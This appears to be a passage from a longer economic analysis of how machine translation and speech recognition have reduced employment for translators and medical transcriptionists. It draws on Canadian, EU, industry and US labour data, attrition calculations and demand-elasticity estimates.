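Canada's Translation Bureau, which translates for federal departments and Parliament, plans to eliminate 339 posts over five years by not replacing people who leave. The translators' union, the Canadian Association of Professional Employees, published the plan's main figures in *Canadian government undermines French language with reckless Translation Bureau cuts* (March 2025). A government document cites an "overall drop" in demand for traditional translation, according to CFJC Today's *Federal union concerned about planned cuts to Translation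 Bureau* (2025). Slator's *Canadian Academics Call on Government to Reverse Cuts to Translation Bureau* attributes that drop partly to AI.

The table shows how the reduction began. It compares figures from the Translation Bureau's *Data and facts for fiscal year 2024–2025* with those from its *Data and facts for fiscal year 2025–2026*. The spending rows are in Canadian dollars and cover the Bureau's main fund, leaving out its services to Parliament.

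| | Year to March 2025 | Year to March 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All employees | 1,269 | 1,172 | −8% |
| Translators | 730 | 683 | −6% |
| Administrative and other support staff | 435 | 383 | −12% |
| Student translators | 69 | 36 | −48% |
| Words translated for departments | 263 million | 210 million | −20% |
| Payroll spending | $118.5 million | $111.2 million | −6% |
| Other spending | $44.6 million | $35.1 million | −21% |

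The Bureau lost 97 employees in a year, more than the average of 68 a year that its plan requires. But work for departments fell much faster than the number of translators. Other spending, which includes payments to outside translators, fell almost exactly as fast as the work did. This is what one would expect if the Bureau protected its staff by buying less from outside, but it doesn't prove that freelancers lost the most, because other spending also covers things like software and equipment.

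Attrition also reduced opportunities for newcomers. The number of student translators fell by nearly half, a much bigger drop than for employed translators.

AI probably accounts for some of the lost work. The Bureau launched its own translation tool, GCtranslate, for federal employees in June 2025, and it had translated about 380 million words by the end of June 2026. The Bureau's language professionals translated 253 million words in the latest financial year, including work for Parliament. According to the Government of Canada's *GCtranslate deployed government-wide to support official languages in the federal public service* (2026), the tool was trained on the Bureau's own bilingual texts and translators assess its results, so translators' past work helped build a tool that competes with their services.

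Much of the text put through GCtranslate would probably never have been sent to paid translators. About 30 percent of it was translated from French to English, compared with 7 percent of the professionals' work. This suggests that many public servants were using the tool to read French documents rather than to publish translations. Departments also bought 14 percent fewer hours of interpreting, which a text translation tool can't explain, so tighter budgets may have reduced the demand for translation too.

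### Translation in the European Union's institutions

The European Commission's translation service shrank from about 2,450 staff in 2013 to 2,000 a decade later. Politico Europe's *EU gives more power to AI translation machines* (2023) attributes the decline to machine translation, which led the service to hire fewer translators. By 2025 the service had 1,895 staff, according to the European Commission's *Key figures for 2025* (2026).

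The 2013 and 2023 figures almost certainly cover all staff, because language experts made up only 68 percent of the 1,895 people employed in 2025. CEPA's *Will AI Topple the European Tower of Babel* describes the figures as numbers of permanent translators.

A fall from 2,450 to 1,895 staff over 12 years is about 2.1 percent a year. If officials stay for 35 years and their ages are evenly spread, nearly 3 percent retire each year. The Commission could therefore have made the whole reduction through retirements, without dismissing anyone.

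The service's yearly output rose from 2 million to 2.5 million pages over the same period, an increase of more than 60 percent per member of staff. The per-person figure exaggerates the effect of software, because the total can include pages by outside translators. In reply to a staff petition against further cuts, the commissioner then responsible for the service described a mix of language technology, freelancers and temporary staff (Hahn, 2020). The institution was therefore also replacing some permanent jobs with less secure ones.

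The latest cuts at the Council of the EU affect translators' assistants. In *LING Restructuring* (2026), published in June, the staff union Union Syndicale objects to the removal of 46 assistant posts from the translation units. The Council will keep 12 of the posts in a mobile team and reassign many of the affected staff to other departments. It is making the cuts because a tool will automate document formatting, but the union says the tool is not yet working. If so, the Council is cutting posts because of savings it expects rather than savings it has already made.

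Attrition can also affect those who stay, as it has at a smaller EU body, the Translation Centre in Luxembourg. Employees told the business magazine Paperjam in 2025 that managers often did not replace staff who left unless a team had fallen below two or three people. One team had shrunk from eight or nine members to three or four. The Centre also sent less work to freelancers. It says that it recruits according to workload and that its current staff can cover the work.

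### Private companies cut contractors and staff

Duolingo, the language-learning app, became a well-known example of AI replacing translators after job cuts in early 2024. Its chief executive, Luis von Ahn, told NPR in an article republished by Michigan Public (*If AI is so good, why are there still so many jobs*) that the company had cut 10 percent of its contractors and no full-time employees, and that AI was only part of the reason. Von Ahn had an interest in playing down the cuts, but he was specific about the work translators still did. He said they checked machine output in the courses and handled all the text on the app's buttons, where a mistake would be serious.

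Larger translation companies have also reduced their own staff. *The 2026 Nimdzi 100* (Nimdzi Insights, 2026), a survey-based report on the language industry, says that some companies cut their in-house linguists and project managers by 20 to 25 percent. Total staffing in the industry fell by less than 5 percent during 2025, which is compatible with cuts of that size at some companies. For example, if a fifth of companies, all of average size, cut their whole staff by 22 percent and the others made no change, the total would fall by 4.4 percent.

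The report attributes some departures to automation and others to linguists quitting because they disliked post-editing or the low pay. Yet 27.6 percent of companies reported a shortage of linguists. A company can have too many people for routine work and still struggle to find someone to check a drug leaflet. It may also have caused its own shortage by making the job so unappealing that its best linguists left.

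| Employer | Date | Number affected | What happened | Account from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's Translation Bureau | 2025–30 | 339 posts planned | Attrition | Canadian Association of Professional Employees; CFJC Today |
| European Commission | 2013–25 | About 555 fewer staff | Less recruitment | Politico Europe; European Commission |
| Council of the EU | June 2026 | 46 assistant posts | 12 posts moved to a mobile team; many staff to be reassigned | Union Syndicale |
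| EU Translation Centre | 2024 | About 10 leavers | Often not replaced | Employees, in Paperjam |
| Duolingo | Early 2024 | 10% of contractors | Cut, partly because of AI | Chief executive, in Michigan Public |
| Some large language companies | 2025 | Up to 20–25% of in-house linguists and project managers | Downsizing | Nimdzi Insights |

### How much of the decline could attrition explain?

The number of American transcriptionists could have fallen as fast as it did almost entirely through attrition. Bureau of Labor Statistics projections imply that about 6,400 people leave the occupation each year, equal to roughly 15 percent of its 42,000 jobs, and that employers replace all but about 190 of them.

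If employers replaced nobody, the number of transcriptionists after t years would be:

N(t) = 42,000 × 0.85^t

Employment would halve in a little over four years without a single layoff. For a slower decline, employers would have to leave only some of the vacancies unfilled:

share of leavers not replaced = yearly decline / yearly turnover

The table applies this to the declines described earlier, assuming that turnover was always 15 percent.

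| Group | Yearly decline | Share of leavers not replaced |
|---|---|---|
| All transcriptionists, 2010–16 | 8.1% | 54% |
| All transcriptionists, 2016–25 | 3.4% | 23% |
| Hospital transcriptionists, 2006–25 | 10.8% | 72% |
| All transcriptionists, projected 2025–35 | 0.4% | 3% |

By this calculation, even hospitals, which lost almost nine in ten of their transcription jobs, could have avoided layoffs by relying on attrition. But many of them did lay people off.

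Turnover also includes people who had little choice about leaving. A transcriptionist who loses her job and becomes a receptionist counts as changing occupation, and one who retires early because her rate per line has halved counts as leaving the labor force. If a third of the people who leave each year do so for reasons like these, voluntary turnover would be 10 percent, too low to explain the decline in hospitals.

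Attrition is also too slow to close a department. If 15 percent of the remaining staff leave each year, a department of 100 people still has 85 after one year and about 20 after ten. A government agency with a five-year plan can wait for people to leave, but a hospital that wants to stop typed dictation on the day its new records system starts has to dismiss, transfer or reassign nearly everyone.

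### What decides the outcome

Apart from how quickly an employer wants to make the change, what happens to workers depends most clearly on whether they are employees or freelancers. A company can usually stop sending a freelancer work without paying severance or finding her another job. Duolingo cut only contractors, and the EU Translation Centre sent less work to its freelancers. In Nimdzi Insights' survey, 25.9 percent of companies were asking their suppliers, many of whom are freelancers in this industry, to lower their rates to offset inflation and economic pressure.

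Permanent public employment seems to protect workers better than union membership. Canada's Translation Bureau and the EU institutions have relied mainly on attrition and reassignment, but The Ottawa Hospital laid off unionised transcriptionists. The unions CUPE and Union Syndicale both complained that employers had not consulted staff first. Unions may still improve severance terms or delay cuts, and they certainly make cuts more visible. These cases are not enough to separate the effect of a union from the effects of secure contracts and budgets that change more slowly.

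Size may help, because a large employer has more jobs to offer, but the employer also has to want to keep the workers. Mayo had other jobs to offer in 2018. UPMC was also large but outsourced its transcriptionists, while the Dallas-area group, with just 24 clinicians, found new work for its scribes.

Workers' chances of moving to another role also depend on whether there are suitable jobs nearby. The Bureau of Labor Statistics lists several occupations with duties similar to a transcriptionist's, and most of them pay more.

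| Occupation | Median pay, 2025 | Compared with transcriptionists | Typical qualification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health information technologist | $68,020 | +68% | Associate's degree |
| Medical records specialist | $51,140 | +27% | Postsecondary certificate |
| Secretary or administrative assistant | $48,310 | +20% | High school diploma |
| Medical assistant | $45,690 | +13% | Postsecondary certificate |
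| Receptionist | $38,010 | −6% | High school diploma |

The move is harder than these medians suggest. Newcomers typically earn less than the median, and a transcriptionist may need a new qualification to become a medical assistant. Most of these jobs are also on site, while many transcriptionists work from home. Someone who chose transcription so that she could care for a relative can't easily take a receptionist job 40 miles away.

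Health care often has plenty of other office work. MGMA cites a survey in which 92 percent of practices had hired or reassigned staff solely to obtain insurers' approval for treatments. Such practices have a use for someone who knows medical terminology, at least until they automate this work as well. In the February 2026 MGMA poll on front-office priorities, 16 percent of respondents named these approvals as their main target for AI.

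### What happened to the workers afterwards

Most reports of layoffs and reassignments appeared before the changes took effect, so they describe what employers offered workers rather than what happened to them. They don't show how many of UPMC's transcriptionists accepted jobs at Nuance or how many of Mayo's found another job at the clinic.

Transcriptionists' median pay in 2025 was 29 percent lower in the category that includes transcription companies than in hospitals. Although these figures compare different people in different places, the gap suggests that workers who followed their jobs to a contractor often took a substantial pay cut. Few probably lost as much as the UPMC transcriptionist in Schaeffer's article, whose pay fell by two-thirds after the outsourcing.

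A hospital transcriptionist who became a medical assistant would have done better, losing only 2 percent of her pay if she earned the median in both jobs. Hospitals may not have paid reassigned workers the median, however, and an employer that wanted to keep experienced people might have matched their old salary.

People who keep their jobs can also end up worse off. In a March 2025 union survey at the EU Translation Centre, 77 percent of translators said their workload was unsustainable, and 66 percent said they were thinking of leaving because of how managers ran the Centre. The union sent the survey to all 184 permanent and other statutory staff, and 73 percent responded, a much higher rate than in most surveys of translators. In the Centre's own survey a year earlier, though, 74 percent of staff rated their well-being at six or more out of ten.

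Some of the employees surely exaggerated. One translator told Paperjam that recent workloads had reached 500 or 600 percent of the normal maximum, but also that output had risen from about eight pages a day to well over ten, an increase of perhaps a third. Even that increase could be exhausting if each page needs careful checking and fewer colleagues share the deadlines.

So far, the unhappiness has not led staff to leave in large numbers. The Centre's turnover fell from 10.2 percent in 2023 to 5.3 percent in 2024. Translators with secure public jobs may stay even if they are unhappy when the outside market is weak. An employer relying on attrition would then wait longer for its workforce to shrink.

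### Why announced cases are a biased sample

The hospital cases make layoffs look more common than they probably were, because local news outlets report closed departments but usually not unfilled vacancies. Freelancers' losses are even less visible. Duolingo's cuts attracted attention because it was a famous company promoting AI, but few reporters notice when an agency stops sending work to a freelance translator.

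What a case seems to show also depends on who publicises it. Unions reported the cuts in Ottawa and at the Council of the EU, and they had reason to emphasise the harm. The manager in Dallas wrote about his own successful plan, and managers whose reassigned scribes soon quit are unlikely to write about it. Employers can also present ordinary cost-cutting as technological progress, or play down AI's role when it would attract criticism.

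The transcription closures, layoffs and buyout offers in the table also involve only about 840 people where numbers are known, even assuming everyone laid off in New Mexico was a transcriptionist. The United States lost about 56,000 transcription jobs between 2006 and 2025, so these cases cover at most 1.5 percent of the decline. Tax or payroll records that follow individual transcriptionists after they leave would give a much better answer, because they would include people whose employers made no announcement.

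## What do the two cases show about automating routine cognitive work?

The two cases show that the share of a job's tasks that software can do poorly predicts how many of those jobs disappear. Transcription shrank more than translation mostly because clinicians could check the software's drafts themselves, and because cheaper notes did not bring in more patients. Translators' clients often can't check a translation, and they had far more text they might want translated. Neither job was fully routine in the sense economists use.

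### Was either job routine?

The usual definition of a routine task, one that follows rules explicit enough to program, comes from Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003), in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*. Adding up invoices is routine. Recognising a friend in an old photograph is not, because nobody can write down the rules they use to do it. In simplified notation, their model is:

Q = (R + C)^(1 − β) × N^β

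Q is output, R is routine labour, C is computer power, N is nonroutine labour, and β is a number between 0 and 1. Because R and C are added together, computers can replace routine workers outright, so routine pay falls with the price of computing. N multiplies the rest, so cheaper computing makes nonroutine workers more productive. Autor and colleagues found that American work had shifted from routine to nonroutine tasks since the 1970s, mainly in the industries that computerised fastest.

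Typing dictation comes close to purely routine work, R in the model, and pay per line fell as the software spread, as the model implies. But only part of the job followed rules. A program can expand abbreviations from a list, but nobody could write rules for telling "hypertension" from "hypotension" in a surgeon's mumbled dictation. In 2003, Autor and colleagues noted that speech recognition could handle words and short phrases but only rudimentary conversation. By their definition, the listening was nonroutine, even though the job looked like typing.

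Translation was less routine than transcription. The same paper quotes the computer scientist Patrick Winston, who said language programs were "derailed by idioms, metaphors, convoluted syntax". That view would put translators in N, the nonroutine category, so better computers should have made them more valuable. The occupation's growth until 2016 is consistent with this, though immigration and trade could also explain it.

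Software took over both tasks by learning from examples. Autor and Thompson (2026), in *Beyond Job Displacement*, describe this as the main difference between AI and earlier software, which could do only what a programmer had spelled out. A translation system finds patterns in millions of translated sentences, including patterns that no linguist has described. Translation and transcription are therefore better seen as early cases of AI than as routine automation, which makes them more relevant to other office workers today, whose jobs also depend on judgement they can't fully explain.

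### How well did risk scores predict what happened?

In *The Future of Employment* (2013), Frey and Osborne estimated the probability that computers could take over each of 702 occupations. They labelled 70 by hand as computerisable or not, then used an algorithm to score the full list. The International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations' labour agency, published newer scores that cover only generative AI in *Generative AI and Jobs* (2025). To produce them, Gmyrek, Berg and colleagues surveyed 1,640 Polish workers about how far AI could automate particular tasks, adjusted the answers with experts' help, and used an AI model to extend them to occupations worldwide.

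| Occupation | Probability of computerisation, 2013 | Exposure to generative AI, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Interpreters and translators | 0.38 | 0.59, including other linguists |
| Medical transcriptionists | 0.89 | No separate score |
| Typists | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Medical secretaries | 0.81 | 0.53 |

The 2013 scores put the two occupations in the right order, but this is weak evidence that the method can predict automation. Transcriptionists were among the 70 occupations that Frey and Osborne had labelled by hand. They had labelled transcriptionists as computerisable, and the number of transcriptionists was already falling. The algorithm's scores did not always match the labels. American Action Forum's *Understanding job loss predictions from artificial intelligence* points out that restaurant servers received a 94 percent risk although the researchers had labelled them safe. Transcriptionists'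 score of 0.89 did match their label, so it is not independent evidence about transcription.

Frey and Osborne had not labelled translators, so the translators' score was a real prediction, but it is nearly impossible to test. A probability of 0.38 is compatible with both the occupation's growth until 2023 and its decline since then.

The ILO's exposure score for translators, interpreters and other linguists is the fourteenth highest of 427 occupations, just below the 0.60 needed for the most exposed group. The score is the unweighted average of six task scores. The highest, 0.70, is for revising and correcting translations, according to *Translators, Interpreters and Other Linguists* on Singulariki, a website that republishes the task scores. But translators now spend more of their time revising. AI can suggest corrections, but a client who can't read the text still needs someone to confirm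 that it is right.

Gmyrek and colleagues say that exposure measures what AI could do if everyone adopted it fully, and that it doesn't forecast job losses. Neither set of scores accounts for how much more text clients will order or who will do the tasks that software leaves. The 2013 list gave physicians a risk of only 0.4 percent. That was a reasonable judgement about their own jobs, but it could not show that they would take over much of the transcriptionists' work.

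### How much would demand have to grow?

The number of jobs depends on how much text there is as well as on how much software can do:

jobs = volume × share a person handles × human hours per unit / yearly hours per job

If post-editing halves the time a translator spends on each page, and clients publish 30 percent of pages as unedited machine translation, the same volume needs 0.7 × 0.5 = 35 percent of the original labour. To keep employment constant, volume would have to rise to 1 / 0.35, or about 2.9 times what it was.

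Whether that happens depends partly on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by one percent. With a constant elasticity ε:

new volume / old volume = (new price / old price)^(−ε)

The table shows the elasticity needed to keep employment constant in the example, assuming translators' hourly pay stays the same and the software costs nothing.

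| Translators' pay as a share of the price | Share of the saving that reaches the buyer | Fall in price | Elasticity needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | All | 65% | 1.0 |
| Half | All | 33% | 2.7 |
| Half | Half | 16% | 5.9 |

Clients have less reason to order more if an agency keeps part of the saving, or if much of the price covers project management and sales, which post-editing doesn't make cheaper. In *How human translators are coping with competition from powerful AI*, the newsletter Understanding AI reported a price cut of 40 percent for translation combining machine and human work. With a cut of that size, the elasticity would have to be about 2.1.

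The real elasticity for paid translation was probably well below that. Frey's figures show that the American industry's revenue fell slightly after inflation between 2012 and 2021, which means an elasticity below 1 if prices also fell. A 2023 report by the market research firm CSA Research, cited in an article on the website of the British translators' institute, ITI (2026), described stagnant growth and lower revenues for language companies as cheap post-editing spread. The lower revenues suggest that clients received a good part of the saving but did not order enough extra work to keep total spending up.

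These revenue figures leave out the translation that people do for themselves with free software, which has grown enormously. MultiLingual's *Translation Economics* says that Google translated 300 trillion words in 2019, compared with about 200 billion by the professional industry. The Google figure is hard to believe, since the company's own recent figure is a trillion words a month, or 12 trillion a year. But even 12 trillion would be 60 times the professionals' total.

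Most of this extra text never reaches a translator. Larsonneur writes in *Visibility as value* that demand for translation is growing but that large technology platforms increasingly meet it with a free feature. Arle Lommel, an analyst at CSA Research, told Understanding AI that the usual alternative to imperfect translation is no translation. If so, the share that people handle falls as the volume rises. Suppose a company used to have people translate 100 manuals and now has 286 translated. If the extra 186 go out as unedited machine translations, translators still have only 35 percent of their old hours.

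According to *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI (2026)*, cheaper output expands an occupation only if buyers buy much more when prices fall and employers cannot easily replace its workers with technology. Translation of ordinary text often meets the first condition but not the second.

Even where people's output grows, it may not grow enough to keep staffing constant. At the European Commission's translation service, output rose by about 25 percent in roughly a decade, but it would have had to rise by about 62 percent to match the increase in how much each employee handled.

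### Why did transcription fall further than translation?

American transcription jobs fell by 57 percent between 2006 and 2025, while the combined number of interpreters and translators rose by 80 percent. Four explanations seem plausible, and some have stronger evidence than others.

A clinic needs about one note for each patient visit, however cheap notes become. The number of transcriptionists would have held steady only if clinicians had dictated 2.3 times as much to them. *Automation and jobs* (Bessen, 2019) found the same limit in the American textile, steel and car industries. Automation added jobs while falling prices led people to buy much more, then cut jobs once people had most of what they wanted. Transcription was already near that second stage when speech recognition arrived, because most visits produced some kind of record.

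Fixed demand explains why nothing made up for the job losses, but not how many jobs disappeared. By Kivi's figures, faster editing accounts for only part of the decline. If hours per job stayed the same, the amount of dictation reaching American transcriptionists must also have fallen by 37 to 46 percent, because clinicians dictated less or hospitals sent the work abroad.

Clinicians could take over from transcriptionists because they already knew what the note should say. This is probably the most important difference between the two occupations. A doctor who dictates "no fever" can see, if she checks the note, that the software has dropped the "no". A German manufacturer that needs its manual in Thai usually has nobody who can tell whether the translation is right.

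If this explanation is correct, translators should be more vulnerable to automation where clients know both languages. Canada's federal government is a good place to check, because many public servants read both English and French. After the government gave them a translation tool, the volume of text departments sent to the Translation Bureau fell by 20 percent in a year. This fits the explanation, though tighter budgets may have caused some of the drop.

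Legal liability explains less than who was already responsible for the text. Mistakes can be expensive in both contracts and medical records, yet hospitals removed transcriptionists even though most software drafts contained clinically significant errors. The physician had always signed the note, so removing the transcriptionist left no gap in accountability. A client that drops its translator has to accept the risk itself, which probably protects certified and legal translation.

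Growth in interpreting could also have offset a collapse in translation within the combined count. If half of the 41,000 people counted in 2006 were translators, and their numbers then fell by 57 percent, as transcriptionists' did, the number of interpreters would have had to grow from 20,500 to about 65,000 by 2025, or 6.3 percent a year for 19 years. That is fast for an occupation whose payroll jobs, counted together with translators', have not grown since 2016. Interpreting probably offset some losses in translation, but not a decline as large as transcription's.

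The Commission's translation service, which handles written text, supports that conclusion. Its staff shrank by about 2 percent a year, while American transcription jobs fell by more than 4 percent a year. The comparison is imperfect because EU officials have unusually secure jobs.

Translation may also be at an earlier stage. The number of interpreters and translators in the United States fell by 2.8 percent a year between 2023 and 2025, close to the average decline of 3.4 percent a year for transcriptionists since 2016. Two years of noisy data are weak evidence, but if the recent rate continued, the gap between the two occupations would look more like a difference in timing.

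### Does the remaining work need more skill or less?

When software takes over some of a job's tasks, pay for the people who remain can rise or fall. Autor and Thompson (2025) argue in *Expertise* that the direction depends on whether software takes the easy tasks or the ones that need expertise. If it takes the easy tasks, the remaining job is harder, so fewer people qualify and pay rises. If it takes the expert tasks, more people can do the remaining work, and the newcomers push pay down.

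Two kinds of clerk illustrate the argument. Both occupations had many routine tasks in 1980.

| Occupation | What software took | Employment, 1980–2018 | Real hourly pay, 1980–2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | Easier tasks, such as basic bookkeeping | 1.62 million to 1.11 million | $13.07 to $18.17 |
| Inventory clerks | Harder tasks, such as computing prices | 0.54 million to 1.48 million | $14.30 to $12.43 |

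To test the idea more widely, Autor and Thompson studied 303 American occupations. They measured expertise by the vocabulary in job descriptions, reasoning that expert tasks are described with rare, field-specific words. When an occupation came to require more expertise, its pay rose and its employment fell relative to other occupations, and the opposite happened when it came to require less.

Automation seems to raise the expertise needed for some translation work and lower it for other work. A machine draft may take care of the plain sentences in a patent and leave the translator the difficult terms, which should require scarcer expertise. For hotel websites, writing fluently in the target language may have been the expert task, and the machine now does it. Checking the result could be open to more people, at lower pay.

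The evidence on translators is mixed in the same way. Lower rates for post-editing, and Merali's finding that slower translators gained most from AI, suggest that ordinary commercial work now needs less expertise. But some companies report a shortage of linguists, which suggests that the hardest work still needs as much expertise as ever. Median pay after inflation has gradually fallen since 2016, but this is weak evidence because the figure excludes freelancers.

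Transcription doesn't fit the pattern, because pay and employment both fell. Autor and Thompson allow that an occupation can lose both jobs and pay when it has fewer tasks to do. In their data, though, occupations that lost tasks shrank without a fall in wages, so transcriptionists' real pay fell more than expected from that data. The loss of better-paid hospital jobs explains part of the drop.

I think there is a more basic problem, which is an assumption in the model.

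It treats each job as a fixed bundle of tasks, in which whoever holds the job must do everything that software leaves and nobody outside the occupation does any of it. That is reasonable for accounting clerks, who still have to reconcile the accounts. But transcriptionists were left with checking the draft, which physicians could do themselves. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* summarises work by Garicano, Li and Wu (2026), who distinguish weak bundles, from which AI can separate one task, from strong bundles, whose tasks stay together. Transcription was a weak bundle, while translation is a stronger one because drafting and checking both require knowledge of the two languages.

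Demand also matters. Autor and Thompson assume an elasticity of demand above 1, and they accept saturated demand as a plausible alternative explanation for the loss of accounting clerks' jobs.

### Do the two cases apply to other office work?

Translation and transcription were unusually easy to automate, outsource and price by the word or line because both produce a separate piece of text that a worker can send from anywhere. They are therefore not representative of office jobs in general, and other occupations have fared better. A forecast based only on transcription would have been wrong about bank tellers, for example. Gmyrek and colleagues recall that cash machines made bank branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them and needed more tellers for other work.

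The subsidies for electronic health records were also unusual. No comparable programme is pushing insurers or law firms to reorganise their paperwork, but they may not need one, since general AI models now work with ordinary documents and email.

The long delay between usable software and job losses is probably the least reliable lesson from the older cases. The dates in the table are approximate because "usable" is a matter of judgement.

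| Job | Usable software | Clear decline | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical transcriptionists | 1994, continuous speech recognition | After 2010 | About 16 years |
| Interpreters and translators | 2006, Google Translate | After 2023 | About 17 years |
| The same, from neural translation | 2016 | After 2023 | About 7 years |
| Virtual scribes at the University of Wisconsin's health system | Late 2022, large language models | By 2026 | Under 4 years |

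The last row covers a single employer, so it can't show how quickly scribes are losing work nationally. But it is the only row about the current kind of software, and an AI scribe needs little more than a phone and a subscription. Today's models improve within months, much faster than early speech recognition did, which leaves workers less time to retrain and employers less time to reduce staff through attrition.

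Autor and Thompson are "highly confident" that most adults in 2030 will have jobs much like today's, and less sure about 2040. The older record supports their forecast for 2030, since even transcription took well over a decade to lose half its jobs. The scribes are a reason to be less confident in that forecast for narrow jobs that consist mainly of producing text.

Freelancing is another reason for caution, because agencies could cut freelance translators' rates and send them less work almost immediately, while an insurance company can't easily halve the salaries of its claims staff. Most offices would probably make smaller pay cuts and leave more vacancies unfilled. Canada's Translation Bureau employs its translators, so it is a better guide to those offices than Upwork. Its number of student translators fell much faster than its number of employed translators.

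Freelance data may still give an early warning. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* reports that data entry and transcription fell by more than a fifth as a share of Upwork job posts, from 1.39 percent in the first half of 2025 to 1.09 percent in the first half of 2026. Yet the category made up only 0.37 percent of the ChatGPT conversations in the report, so clients were presumably using specialised transcription software instead. Of 63 kinds of work, 43 followed the pattern of losing share on Upwork if they were relatively common in ChatGPT and gaining share if they were not. The 20 exceptions are a reason not to treat heavy AI use as proof of job loss, although OpenAI and Upwork wrote the report, and Upwork has an interest in showing that clients still need freelancers.

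Displaced office workers may also have fewer kinds of jobs to move into than transcriptionists did. Speech recognition could type a report but not answer the phone, update a patient's file or schedule an operation, so a transcriptionist could look for work doing those tasks. Generative AI can help with all of them. The ILO's exposure scores are 0.57 for receptionists, 0.58 for general secretaries and 0.52 for medical records technicians, all close to the translators' 0.59. Medical assistants score only 0.35, probably because they do much of their work in person with patients.

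Finally, post-editing may not last. Autor and Thompson point out that teams of humans and computers briefly played better chess than either did alone, until the computers no longer benefited from human help. Translation may be approaching that point for some texts. In the 2026 WMT results, human post-editing ranked below six machine systems under one averaging method, but second overall under another. If clients decide editing adds too little, the share of text that people handle could fall much further. In the earlier example, if that share fell from 70 to 20 percent, volume would have to rise tenfold, instead of 2.9 times, to keep the same number of translators employed.
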